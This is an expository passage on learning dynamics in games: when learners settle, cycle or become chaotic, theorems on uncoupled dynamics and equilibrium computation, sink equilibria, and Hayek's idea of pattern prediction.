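Whether forecasting from similar past states works for chaos depends on the attractor's *dimension*, roughly the number of independent ways the state can vary while staying on the attractor. A limit cycle has a dimension of 1, even if the state consists of 98 quantities. To find a past state that matches the present one to within a tenth of its range in every independent direction, the forecaster needs about 100 records in two dimensions, 100,000 in five and 10²⁰ in twenty. Sato and colleagues put the practical limit at about five dimensions.

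Galla and Farmer conclude that a cleverer learner couldn't use past data to do better, and conjecture that some games are inherently unlearnable because any learning algorithm would end in high-dimensional chaos. Their conclusion is sound for an observer who has only the record of past play. But their equations are deterministic, so someone who knew both payoff tables and every attraction could calculate the next state, and probably several after it. The conjecture also covers all learning rules, while the dimensions come from simulations of one. A new kind of learner would change the path of play as well as try to predict it.

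The chaotic games have a regularity that can be described without forecasting the path of play. Galla and Farmer tracked the players' total payoff and found bursts of large changes separated by quiet periods, a pattern known as *clustered volatility*. Very large changes were also more frequent than under a bell curve. Both patterns also occur in financial markets, and Galla and Farmer suggest that complicated games may simply produce them.

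That is a reasonable explanation of why the patterns are so widespread, but it is weak evidence about any particular market. The model has no prices and only two players. Clustered volatility also appeared in the group experiments with a minority-type game. If several mechanisms produce the same pattern, finding it in a market doesn't show which of them caused it.

Galla and Farmer also compared their parameters with those that other researchers had fitted to people's choices. The pooled data gave an α/β of about 0.03, which could place people in or near the chaotic region unless the game is close to zero-sum. However, the value varied widely between games, and the games had only a few moves. The simplified rule also assumes that people learn as much from moves they didn't play as from those they did, but the fitted values range from learning nothing from unplayed moves to learning almost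 as much from them as from played ones. The claim that people learn near the edge of chaos is therefore a guess about larger games.

### More than two players

Sanders and colleagues extended the model to more players, and their examples show how sharply behaviour can change with memory. These four have three players with 20 moves each, partly opposed interests (a correlation setting of −0.5) and an intensity of choice of 0.05:

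| Memory loss α | α/β | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | Fixed point |
| 0.038 | 0.76 | Limit cycle |
| 0.037 | 0.74 | Low-dimensional chaos |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | High-dimensional chaos |

A forecaster who estimated the memory loss as 0.04, give or take 10 per cent, could not tell the second case from the third. The first and last cases are much easier to tell apart.

The main result is that the region with a single stable outcome shrinks as players are added, and appears to vanish as the number of players goes to infinity. Two-player zero-sum games become chaotic only as the ratio α/β approaches zero, but zero-sum games with three or more players are chaotic over a range of ratios.

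Sanders and colleagues calculated where the boundary lies when the number of moves is infinite, then used small simulations to check that the calculation was reasonably accurate. They could not rely on simulations alone because even a game with ten players and ten moves each needs 100 billion random payoffs.

They describe chaos as the norm for complicated games with many players, which is too broad. When the players' interests agree, the region with many fixed points grows instead. Those players still settle, but where they settle depends on where they started. A forecaster will be right to expect them to stop changing, but will usually be wrong about the particular outcome.

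Sanders and colleagues compare the ratio β/α to the Reynolds number, which engineers use to predict turbulence. Memory loss (α) damps the players' movements, much as viscosity damps a fluid's, while the intensity of choice (β) drives them. To predict whether play would settle, cycle or become chaotic, a forecaster would calculate the correlation from the payoff table, estimate α and β from how the same people had learned in other games, and look up the result on the map for that number of players. The forecaster wouldn't need to know the starting point.

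Engineers can check the Reynolds number's threshold in real pipes, but the map of when learning settles, cycles or becomes chaotic comes from random games and one family of learning rules. Its usefulness elsewhere depends on how closely real games and learners resemble those.

### Games with best-reply cycles

In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017) tested whether the results depend on the learning rule. They started with the crude players of the first section, who each make the best reply to the other's last move. In a game with several moves, such players either reach a pure Nash equilibrium or enter a *best-reply cycle*, as in matching pennies. Some games contain both, and the starting point determines which the players reach.

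Pangallo and colleagues measured how much of a game the cycles occupy by dividing the number of moves per player that belong to cycles by that number plus the number of pure equilibria. A game with one cycle of two moves per player and one equilibrium scores 2/3. They then generated 1,000 random games with 20 moves per player and ran six more realistic learning rules on each game from 100 starting points. The rules included replicator dynamics, experience-weighted attraction, a version of it that looks one step ahead, and *fictitious play*, in which a player makes the best reply to the opponent's whole history of moves.

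The score, which anyone can calculate from the payoff table without simulating any learning, explained more than 75 per cent of the variation in how often each rule failed to converge. It predicts much less about a single game, and the rules often differed in which games they converged in. Play failed to converge in some games without cycles, while fictitious play often reached a mixed equilibrium in games with cycles.

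Learners that did not settle usually behaved chaotically rather than following the best-reply cycles. Pangallo and colleagues suggest that the cycles are a sign of a more complicated structure in the payoffs.

Best-reply cycles become more common as games get larger. When the players' payoffs are uncorrelated, one game in eight has a cycle if each player has two moves. With 30 moves each, 84 per cent of games have at least one cycle and 36 per cent have no pure equilibrium. Cycles are also more common when the players' interests are opposed. With ten moves each and a correlation of −0.7 between their payoffs, 97.3 per cent of games have at least one cycle.

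This seems to contradict Galla and Farmer, who found that zero-sum games were the most likely to settle. The difference probably lies in how sharply the players respond. Galla and Farmer used an intensity of choice of 0.01, at which players of matching pennies settle with almost any amount of forgetting. Pangallo and colleagues used a far higher intensity, at which forgetting may not be enough to make players settle. A forecaster therefore can't predict the regime from the degree of competition without also knowing how sharply players respond.

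More importantly, random games may not be representative of the games people actually play. People choose the rules of auctions, markets and road networks, and may choose ones that are easy to learn. Economists have proved that various learning rules converge in several classes of games without best-reply cycles, such as coordination games. Although these classes make up a tiny fraction of all large games, they could account for much of what people play.

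Pangallo and colleagues acknowledge this and compare their work with that of the ecologist Robert May, who showed in the 1970s that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable. Many real ecosystems have lasted a long time, but May's result was still useful because it led ecologists to ask how real ecosystems differ from random ones. The comparison is less reassuring for games, since nobody has established that complicated real games are stable.

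In *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) worked out how experience-weighted attraction behaves in every game with two players and two moves. If one move is clearly better, learners who respond quickly settle close to the Nash equilibrium. If the players need to coordinate, like the two drivers on the narrow road, they settle at one of the pure equilibria. Only games like matching pennies commonly produce cycles or low-dimensional chaos.

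Players who forget quickly or respond weakly settle in all these games, but the mixture of actions they settle on may be far from the equilibrium. A revised version of the study, *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (2017), adds that learners in the prisoner's dilemma may settle at mutual cooperation, which is not an equilibrium when the game is played once.

### Drivers who forget

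Choosing between two roads should be one of the easiest cases because it is a *potential game*, in which every driver who changes to a faster road also lowers one common quantity. Learners who take small enough steps keep lowering this quantity until they reach the equilibrium. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when the steps are larger.

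In one model, a large population of drivers uses experience-weighted attraction to choose between two roads, and the delay on each road is proportional to its traffic. If the roads are equally slow when 40 per cent of drivers take the first one, that split is the Nash equilibrium. When more than 40 per cent took the first road yesterday, some drivers will switch today. If they respond strongly enough, so many switch that the first road's share falls below 40 per cent. More drivers mean longer delays and so stronger responses, which makes heavy traffic harder to stabilise.

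Bielawski and colleagues proved that the behaviour of drivers who forget nothing becomes chaotic when they respond strongly enough, unless the equilibrium is an exact half-and-half split. Forgetting can prevent the chaos. For the 40 per cent equilibrium, their formula implies that a memory loss of more than a third produces a two-day cycle instead.

With a memory loss of one half and the strong response used in one of the paper's illustrations, the model's equation gives a cycle in which 99 per cent of drivers take the first road one day and almost none take it the next. This cycle is easy to forecast, but the average delay is about twice what it would be at equilibrium.

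In this example, forgetting makes daily traffic predictable but moves the average share on the first road to about 50 per cent. An equilibrium forecast of 40 per cent would therefore be wrong even for the average. Without forgetting, the average is exactly 40 per cent, even though daily traffic is chaotic.

A correct average share would not mean that drivers do well, because delays on crowded days outweigh the savings on quiet ones. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* contrasts the chaos in its own model with the chaos in rock-paper-scissors, where players earn their equilibrium payoffs on average. In its model, agents' interests are closely aligned, and chaos leaves them worse off than at equilibrium because they persistently fail to coordinate and so waste shared resources.

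### People who cycle

Sato and colleagues supported their doubts about equilibrium by citing the website of the World Rock-Paper-Scissors Society, whose members try to outguess each other, but laboratory experiments provide better evidence. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014), people played repeatedly against randomly assigned opponents. The proportions choosing rock, paper and scissors cycled persistently, which would not happen if everyone randomised independently as the Nash equilibrium requires. A model of how individuals respond to their last result matched the cycling without any adjustable parameters.

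*An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* varied the reward for winning. In each session, 12 people played 100 rounds. In equilibrium, each move is played a third of the time whatever the reward, so an equilibrium forecast of how people divide among the moves is the same for every reward.

Lopsided divisions were more common when a win was worth 1.1 times as much as a tie than when it was worth two or four times as much, as evolutionary models predict. Twelve people choosing at random will also sometimes divide unevenly, so the comparison between rewards is stronger evidence than the uneven divisions themselves.

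People who think harder about one another do not necessarily stop cycling. Frey and Goldstone (2013), in *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning*, studied a game that rewards players for thinking exactly one step ahead of the rest of their group. The groups settled into stable cycles driven by the players' reasoning, which went about two steps ahead and deepened by roughly half a step with each session.

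These experiments count against Sato and colleagues' expectation that intelligent players would exploit a regular cycle until it disappeared. The cycles appeared in the behaviour of groups, and a group's movement may be harder to profit from than a single opponent's habits. The experiments also did not test whether high-dimensional chaos occurs in people's play, because rock-paper-scissors has only three moves, while the chaotic simulations had 20 or more per player.

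## What has been proved about learning and Nash equilibrium

Simulations show that some learning rules fail to settle in some games, but a better rule might still reach equilibrium in all of them. Mathematicians have studied this possibility by proving theorems about whole classes of learning rules. Each theorem has conditions that some rules don't meet.

### How long it takes to find an equilibrium

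Someone who forecasts an equilibrium has to find it first. In a two-player zero-sum game, a computer can do this quickly by linear programming, as *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains. Nobody knows a fast method that works for all games. Milionis and colleagues cite a series of proofs, beginning in 2006, that finding a Nash equilibrium in general is PPAD-complete.

PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be very hard to find. The standard example uses an enormous network of numbered points joined by one-way arrows. Each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the points form separate lines and loops. A short program gives the neighbours of any point. Given a point where a line starts, the task is to find the end of a line. The line must end because the network is finite, but if the points have 100-digit numbers,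 following it could take longer than the age of the universe.

A problem in the class is *complete* if a fast method for solving it would also solve every other problem in the class quickly. Finding a Nash equilibrium is complete in this sense. A classic algorithm for two-player games follows this kind of line from an artificial starting point to an equilibrium. Every line has two ends, and every end except the starting point is an equilibrium, so a game without special ties between payoffs has an odd number of equilibria.

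This limits learning too, because a computer can simulate learners. If some practical learning rule brought players to equilibrium within a reasonable number of rounds in every game, a programmer could find equilibria quickly by running it. So no such rule exists unless all PPAD problems have fast solutions, which most computer scientists doubt but nobody has disproved. This holds even if the players share everything they know. But the result concerns the hardest large games, and it doesn't rule out players reaching equilibrium eventually.

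### Players who don't know one another's payoffs

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) calls a learning rule *uncoupled* if a player's adjustments depend on everyone's behaviour and the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Best reply, fictitious play and replicator dynamics are uncoupled. So is most everyday learning, because people can usually see what others do more easily than why they do it.

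Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no smooth uncoupled rule leads to Nash equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with only one equilibrium. One of their proofs uses a three-player game that James Jordan published in 1993. In an equivalent version, each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. Each player earns 1 if satisfied and 0 otherwise.

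The three can't all be satisfied, because if 1 matches 2 and 2 matches 3, then 3 matches 1. In six of the eight possible combinations, exactly one player is unsatisfied:

| Faces of players 1, 2, 3 | Unsatisfied player | After that player switches |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | 3 | HHT |
| HHT | 2 | HTT |
| HTT | 1 | TTT |
| TTT | 3 | TTH |
| TTH | 2 | THH |
| THH | 1 | HHH |

These six combinations form a cycle, with a total payoff of 2 at every step. In the other two combinations, HTH and THT, nobody is satisfied. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time. Each player is then satisfied half the time, so the average total payoff is 1.5.

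A change in player 3's payoffs shows why an uncoupled rule fails here. If player 3's prize for showing heads against tails rises from 1 to 1.1, player 3 is indifferent only if player 1 shows heads with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 52.4 per cent. As in the matching pennies game with the seven-penny prize, changing one player's payoff moves another player's equilibrium probability. A rule that always leads to equilibrium must therefore leave player 1 at rest at 52.4 per cent when the other two are at 50.

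But player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule makes player 1 behave identically in both. In Jordan's original game, player 1 therefore also stays at 52.4 per cent while the others are at 50. The same argument applies to any probability near a half and to each of the other players, so none of them corrects their own departure from equilibrium.

Near the equilibrium, any small departure is a combination of three independent movements, and each grows or shrinks at its own rate. Without self-correction, the three rates must add up to zero, so the movements cannot all shrink. For players who follow the slope of their own payoffs, a departure towards HTH or THT shrinks at a rate of 2. The other two movements form a spiral that grows at a rate of 1 and carries the players outwards towards the cycle.

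The proof doesn't assume that players try to improve their payoffs, so making them more rational would not help them reach equilibrium. Knowing the other players' payoffs would help because, as Hart and Mas-Colell point out, a rule with access to all the payoffs could calculate the equilibrium and move directly to it. The theorem is also limited to deterministic, smooth rules that respond only to the current state. Under its definition, a rule succeeds only if small departures from equilibrium shrink at a steady rate.

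### What memory and chance can add

One way round the theorem is to let players track extra information, such as the recent trend in their payoffs, and act on what they expect to happen next. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) proves that for any given mixed equilibrium, some rule of this kind can stabilise it, but that every such rule fails in some other game. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) gives an example of two four-player games in which the players have the same payoff tables and the same equilibrium but face different opponents. An anticipating version of replicator dynamics can reach the equilibrium in one game but not in the other.

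Random experimentation helps more. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can be almost certain to reach a pure equilibrium if one exists. For example, each player can repeat their action if no one changed their action between the two periods and their own was a best reply, and otherwise choose at random. Once the players play an equilibrium twice in a row, they stay there. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong survey this work in the introduction to *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026). They report that remembering only one period is not enough in general, that random experimentation with a finite memory can bring play close to equilibrium in every finite game, and that some procedures do this even when players can't see one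 another's actions.

These procedures are closer to trying combinations at random than to learning from experience. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 combinations, and if only one of them is an equilibrium, the rule just described takes roughly a million rounds to play it twice in a row. Cleverer rules can't avoid the problem altogether. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that in some games with two actions per player, the number of rounds that uncoupled players need grows exponentially with the number of players, even if they only have to get close to an equilibrium. This result doesn't depend on an unproved assumption about PPAD. It holds because the information that determines the equilibrium is divided among the players, who can exchange it only through their actions in the game.

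It often doesn't matter to a forecaster whether agents never reach equilibrium or reach it after a million rounds, because a market or a bar will have changed long before then.

### A game whose equilibria form a ring

Milionis and colleagues dropped the condition that players ignore one another's payoffs. They allowed every learning rule that is continuous, deterministic and memoryless, so the next step depends only on the players' current mixed strategies. They proved that in some games no such rule converges to the Nash equilibria. The result depends on a precise definition of convergence.

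The definition uses *chain recurrence*. A state is chain recurrent if players who start there can return to it with occasional nudges, however small the nudges have to be. States at rest and states on a cycle are chain recurrent even without nudges. Other states can be too. On a circular track where everything moves clockwise except at one resting point, a marker placed just beyond that point travels almost all the way round and then approaches the point without passing it. A push of any size, however small, can eventually carry it past, so every place on the track is chain recurrent. Charles Conley proved in the 1970s that any system of this kind eventually approaches its chain recurrent states, whether they form points, cycles or something chaotic. Milionis and colleagues therefore say that a rule converges to the Nash equilibria if its chain recurrent states are exactly those equilibria.

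Their counterexample is a variant of rock-paper-scissors that Kohlberg and Mertens published in 1986. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Centre | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six cells are pure equilibria: top left, top right, centre right, centre middle, bottom middle and bottom left. A line of equilibria, on which one player mixes two equally good actions, joins each cell to the next. The equilibria therefore form a six-sided ring in the four-dimensional space of mixed strategies.

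That space has no hole but the ring of equilibria does, which makes convergence impossible. Similarly, the points of a flat disc cannot all move continuously to its rim, because neighbouring points near the middle would have to separate and head for opposite sides. Milionis and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the ring using the Conley index, a tool that detects such holes.

They summarise the theorem by saying that any dynamics has starting points that don't end up at a Nash equilibrium. This is slightly stronger than what they prove. A rule could lead players from every starting point straight to the same equilibrium on the ring. It would fail their definition only because players who started at another equilibrium would leave it. So the theorem shows that, under any rule, some players cycle, settle at a state that isn't an equilibrium, or leave an equilibrium. Leaving an equilibrium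 would be strange in most games, but it is less strange here because at every point on the ring at least one player is indifferent between two actions.

The theorem also holds for *approximate* equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by switching, provided that amount is at most about 0.09 on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1, or 0.27 in the units of the table. This is because the approximate equilibria of this game form a thicker ring, which still has a hole when the permitted gain is 0.09. The hole closes somewhere between 0.09 and 0.12. The theorem still holds if all the payoffs change slightly.

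The approximate version is limited in the same way as the exact one. It shows that no learning rule's chain recurrent states are exactly the approximate equilibria, but it leaves open the possibility that all players end up at one particular approximate equilibrium.

Milionis and colleagues identify two larger limits. The first is that the exact theorem needs a *degenerate* game, one with special ties between payoffs, like those in the table. For any other game, they construct a rule that works by picking an equilibrium in advance and moving the players directly towards it, at a speed proportional to the total they could gain by switching to their best replies. The speed falls to zero at every equilibrium, so players who start at a different one stay there. But whoever writes the rule must first find an equilibrium, which is PPAD-complete. Milionis and colleagues conjecture that no rule can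 avoid this difficulty.

The theorem's second limit is that it excludes procedures that use chance or memory. The paper acknowledges that random procedures like those of Hart and Mas-Colell can almost certainly converge to approximate equilibria. People and programs often use both chance and memory, so the theorem doesn't settle how they will behave. But it does refute the general claim that a good enough adjustment process must lead to equilibrium.

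### The case for equilibrium

Learning provably works in some important classes of games, and a defender of equilibrium analysis can add that people rarely play games designed as counterexamples. In potential games, such as the choice between two roads, every switch to a better action moves one common quantity in the same direction, so players who switch one at a time never return to an earlier combination of actions. There are finitely many combinations, so the players must eventually stop at a pure equilibrium. *Preference graphs* (Biggar and Shames, 2025) reports that fictitious play also converges in these games. Players who switch simultaneously in large steps can still overshoot, as the chaotic drivers did.

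Two-player zero-sum games are the other main case. Hart and Mas-Colell explain that uncoupled rules can succeed in both cases because a player who knows that the game is zero-sum can work out the opponent's payoffs from their own, and potential games link the players' payoffs in a similar way. In zero-sum games, however, the usual guarantee comes from the theory of *no-regret learning* and applies to the average of play over time.

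A player's *regret* is how much more per round the player would have earned by using the best single action in every round, with the others' moves unchanged. Under a no-regret rule, regret shrinks to zero or below, whatever the others do. Multiplicative weights, a step-by-step version of replicator dynamics, is a no-regret rule if its steps are suitably small.

If both players of matching pennies have no regret, their average play must be an equilibrium. Suppose Even has averaged A pennies a round. Because Even has no regret, always playing the same face would not have earned more than A against Odd's actual moves. Even therefore could not earn more than A if Odd mixed heads and tails at random in the proportions Odd has played so far. Odd has averaged −A and, by the same reasoning, could not earn more than −A against Even's proportions. So Even earns exactly A when both players mix in their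 past proportions, and neither can gain by switching. The argument works for any two-player zero-sum game, but it does not show whether play settles down.

In other games, no-regret learners reach a weaker kind of equilibrium, the *coarse correlated equilibrium*. It assigns a frequency to each combination of actions, such that no player would have gained by always playing one fixed action instead. For example, the two drivers on the narrow road could both keep left on half the days and both keep right on the other half. Each driver's choice depends on the other's, which a Nash equilibrium doesn't allow. In every game, the frequencies produced by no-regret learners approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, almost by definition, since having no regret means that no fixed action would have done better.

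This generality makes the forecast vaguer. In Jordan's game, if the six combinations in the cycle occur equally often, each player is satisfied two thirds of the time, whereas any fixed face would have satisfied them only half the time. The cycle is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, and so is the Nash equilibrium. Every coarse correlated equilibrium gives each player an average payoff of at least a half, because one of the two fixed faces always satisfies the player at least half the time. The theory therefore predicts a total payoff between 1.5 and 2, and the Nash equilibrium gives the lowest total.

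Milionis and colleagues report that, in practically all games, a family of standard no-regret rules fails to stabilise equilibria in which any player randomises. They also list several newer algorithms whose actual play, not just their average play, converges in zero-sum games.

### Why an average can settle while play cycles

An average settles if later play has less and less influence on it. When every lap of a cycle takes the same time, the thousandth lap makes up only a thousandth of the record, so it hardly changes the average. This happens in matching pennies under the continuous-time version of fictitious play, where the players always choose the best reply to the whole record. They cycle through the four combinations of heads and tails forever, each lap takes the same time, and the average approaches half heads and half tails.

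Jordan's game behaves differently under the same rule. An unsatisfied player switches only once the record of past payoffs favours the other face, and by then the record has grown longer. If play starts at HHH, with player 1 indifferent and players 2 and 3 each favouring heads by one unit of past payoff, the players spend 1 unit of time at HHH, 2 at HHT, 3 at HTT, 5 at TTT, 8 at TTH and 13 at THH, then 21 at HHH again. The lengths of the stays are Fibonacci numbers, because each stay from the third onward is as long as the previous two together.

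By the time each stay ends, it makes up more than a third of the whole record, so the average never settles. Player 1's share of heads is 19 per cent after the first lap, rises to 82 per cent half a lap later, and keeps swinging over almost the same range for ever. Apart from the small effect of the starting position, no player would at any point have done better by always choosing the same face. The frequencies therefore continue to satisfy the condition for a coarse correlated equilibrium but don't approach any particular one.

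A forecast of heads half the time on average would be wrong here however long the game lasted, but a forecast of a total payoff of 2 would always be right. Lloyd Shapley had found the same kind of widening cycle in a two-player game in 1964, which surprised people who thought that learning justified the Nash equilibrium.

### Forecasting from a graph of preferences

Some researchers have concluded that the equilibrium concept is at fault rather than the learners. Papadimitriou and Piliouras argued in 2019 that the meaning of a game is whatever learning players end up doing, and proposed a way to approximate it. Their method starts with a *preference graph*, in which each point is a combination of pure actions. When two combinations differ in only one player's action, an arrow points to the one that player prefers.

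A *sink equilibrium* is a set of combinations in which following the arrows can lead from any combination to any other, but never out of the set. A strict pure Nash equilibrium is a sink equilibrium with one member. Every game has at least one sink equilibrium, and a computer can find them all in time roughly proportional to the size of the payoff table. A game has a potential, in the loosest sense, exactly when its preference graph contains no cycles.

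The table for Jordan's game lists the arrows within the sink equilibrium, which consists of the six combinations in the cycle. Every arrow from HTH and THT leads into it. The graph therefore predicts endless cycling with a total payoff of 2, as in the Fibonacci example. This total exceeds the total at the Nash equilibrium, and Biggar and Shames report a result of Kleinberg and colleagues that the difference can be arbitrarily large in other versions of the game.

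In some games, though, a sink equilibrium rules nothing out. The four combinations in matching pennies form a single cycle, so the sink equilibrium contains all of them. The graph correctly shows that play may cycle, but it doesn't give the average of play, as the Nash equilibrium does. The table of combinations can also be too large to search. The 100 people who might go to the El Farol bar have about 10³⁰ combinations of choices, so a method that examines each one is useless there without a shortcut.

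### Where the graph and the learners disagree

Biggar and Shames proved in 2023 that every attractor of replicator dynamics contains at least one sink equilibrium, so a game can have only finitely many attractors. They conjectured that each attractor contains exactly one sink equilibrium, but Biggar and Papadimitriou disproved this in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (2025).

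The graph fails because its arrows change one player's action at a time, whereas learners all adjust at once. One of the counterexamples contains a small game in which three players choose A or B, and each earns 1 if an odd number of them choose B. From AAA, any one player gains by switching to B, but after that no player gains by switching, so no path of arrows leads to BBB. But suppose that all three choose B with the same small probability w. Under replicator dynamics, w changes at the rate w(1 − w)(2w − 1)², which is never negative. The probability rises to one half, and any upward push there, however small, makes it rise to 1, taking the players from AAA to BBB.

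Biggar and Papadimitriou embed this small game in a larger one where AAA and BBB belong to different sink equilibria. Any attractor that contains AAA must also contain BBB, so the larger game has fewer attractors than sink equilibria. They also build a more complicated example with only two players.

This problem may matter less in practice than it seems to. In the three-player example, the players reach BBB only if the probabilities are exactly equal. If they differ even slightly, the players end up with just one of them choosing B, which is the outcome the arrows point to. An attractor has to draw in every nearby state, including improbable ones, so a rare path can enlarge it without changing what players usually do.

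The strict definition of an attractor can also mislead by including too much. Biggar and Papadimitriou describe a game with two rows and three columns in which one column always earns less than another. Replicator dynamics eliminates the inferior column whenever both players initially give every action positive probability. Yet the only attractor is the whole space of strategies, including states that use that column, so a forecast based on the attractor would allow for behaviour that disappears.

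They also found a condition under which the sink equilibria of a two-player game determine its attractors exactly. The condition applies to every two-by-two part of the payoff table that has three of its four combinations inside a sink equilibrium. If each player switches alone from the combination diagonally opposite the fourth, the changes in their own payoffs must sum to zero or less. Zero-sum games and Shapley's game satisfy the condition, and a computer can check it quickly.

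*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) gives a fast test of whether learners will keep following a proposed cycle after a small disturbance. The test represents each arrow in the cycle as a matrix that describes how the players' accumulated payoffs change before the next switch. Multiplying the matrices gives the effect of a whole lap. The cycle is stable if one pattern of payoffs grows faster than all others and keeps the players switching in the right order. In Jordan's game, that pattern grows about 18-fold per lap, the same factor by which the Fibonacci stays lengthen.

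The test gives the same answer for replicator dynamics as for the smooth form of fictitious play, so an observer who can't tell which rule people follow can still predict the cycle. Biggar and Papadimitriou also prove that a sink equilibrium that consists of a single cycle is always an attractor of replicator dynamics, whatever the sizes of the payoffs. In that case, a forecaster needs to know only which outcomes each player prefers.

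For other cycles, the arrows alone do not determine whether learners will keep following them. When one of two players has only two actions, for instance, the graph can contain cycles of many lengths, but learners persistently follow only those with four steps. In other games, learners may keep to a cycle that has arrows leading out of it, depending on the sizes of the payoffs. Most stable cycles have such arrows. They draw in players from a range of starting points, but they are not attractors in the strict sense.

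The test also needs a cycle to examine. Biggar and Papadimitriou leave open whether a computer can quickly find a stable cycle, or even tell whether a game has one. Their results don't cover chaotic play.

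## Pattern prediction and explanation of the principle, tested on an artificial stock market

An observer of the El Farol bar can predict how often it will be full, but not on which Thursdays. Friedrich Hayek argued in "Degrees of Explanation" (1955) and "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" (1964) that predictions of this kind are often the best that economics can offer. Decades later, Arthur and Holland built a simulated stock market that can be used to test his argument.

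### Hayek's two terms

Hayek said that to predict a particular event, a scientist needs a theory of which circumstances matter and data on those circumstances. In an economy or an ecosystem, too many circumstances matter for anyone to know them all. The scientist may still have an *explanation of the principle*, an account of the mechanism that produces a kind of outcome. This supports a *pattern prediction*, which gives the kind of order that will appear but not its details.

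Hayek compared such a theory to an algebraic equation, which describes a class of cases until someone replaces the letters with numbers. Suppose Even, in matching pennies, wins k pennies instead of one when both players show heads. Odd's equilibrium probability of heads is then 2/(k + 3). A forecaster who knows only that k is more than 1 can't calculate this number, but can predict that Odd will show heads less than half the time and that Even will show heads exactly half the time.

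Hayek's favourite example was Darwin's theory of natural selection. It explains how species adapt to their surroundings, but nobody could gather enough details to derive which species exist. His example from economics was Léon Walras's equations relating the prices and quantities of all goods. With complete data, the equations would give every price, but Hayek agreed with the economist Vilfredo Pareto that it would be "absurd" to suppose that anyone could find all the data.

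A pattern prediction can be false because it rules out some outcomes. The theory of natural selection does not predict which animals will evolve, but Hayek wrote in the 1964 essay that it would be refuted if horses began to give birth to young with wings.

The philosopher Karl Popper preferred theories that a few observations could refute, and Hayek was willing to give up some of this testability in return for understanding. An introduction to a reprint of *The theory of complex phenomena* suggests that the loss may be smaller than it seems. A theory of regimes can give the exact boundary between ordered and disordered behaviour, such as the minority game's critical ratio of 0.34, and an experimenter can test that boundary.

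In his Nobel lecture, Hayek warned that economists can obtain only limited quantitative data about what they study. He also rejected as "fundamentally false" the theory that unemployment comes from too little total demand, though he thought it was the only theory of unemployment with strong quantitative support. He may have been right that economists neglect what they can't measure. But anyone free to set aside strong measurements can also protect a mistaken theory, so a forecaster should say in advance which outcomes would contradict the predicted pattern.

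### Missing data and missing theory

*Lesser degrees of explanation* (Scheall, 2015) distinguishes two obstacles to prediction. A scientist has a *data problem* when their theory is complete but they don't know the values to put into it, and a *theory problem* when their theory leaves out something important, so that even complete data would not be enough to predict the outcome. Hayek wrote mostly about missing data, but Scheall finds the theory problem implicit in Hayek's other work, for example in his complaint that Keynes's *Treatise on Money* had no theory of capital.

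Scheall grades predictions by how much they rule out, from degree 0 if they exclude nothing to degree 1 if they exclude every event but one. A prediction from a complete theory without data falls in between. If the theory also lacks a parameter, he argues, part of the pattern will be missing, and the scientist can make only a *partial* pattern prediction. Nobody can say in general whether a complete theory with little data rules out more than a rough theory with much data.

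Contrary to this account, leaving out a parameter can make a prediction wrong, not just less detailed. The equilibrium theory of matching pennies leaves out how fast players forget and how sharply they respond. When Even's prize is seven pennies, the theory predicts that Even will show heads half the time, but among the forgetful learners described earlier, Even showed heads 72 per cent of the time. The theory correctly predicted that Odd would show heads less than half the time, and Odd settled at 29 per cent, but the theory gives no way to tell which of its two predictions to trust.

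Scheall adds that a complete theory must specify how far conditions can change before one kind of order replaces another. A forecaster who knows the pattern but not these limits can't tell when to stop relying on it.

### What a model permits and what it forbids

Hands (2018) says in *Hypothetical Pattern Explanations in Economic Science* that biologists routinely use models of the kind Hayek had in mind. His main example, taken from the philosophers Rohwer and Rice, is the Hawk–Dove game, which models animals of one species competing for a resource. A Hawk fights until it wins or is injured, while a Dove gives way to a Hawk and shares with another Dove.

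Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning the resource adds 2 to an animal's payoff and an injury subtracts 10. When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to win or be injured, so each averages −4. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 2 and the Dove gets nothing. Two Doves get 1 each. Hawks and Doves do equally well when one animal in five is a Hawk, and then only one encounter in 25 is a fight.

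Rohwer and Rice think the model shows that natural selection among individuals is compatible with restraint, a pattern seen in many species. They don't regard it as an explanation of restraint in any particular species, because real animals differ in strength and have more than two strategies. Hands argues that some economic models work the same way. The textbook model of a competitive market, for instance, explains why prices tend to fall when new firms enter, although hardly any real market meets all the model's assumptions.

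Holland's exploratory models usually show only that a mechanism can produce a pattern, whereas Hayek's pattern predictions must also rule out outcomes that the mechanism can't produce. A modeller can derive such a prediction from an exploratory model by running it under every plausible setting and looking for outcomes that never occur. In the Hawk–Dove model, for example, a population made up entirely of Hawks is never stable when an injury reduces fitness by more than the resource increases it.

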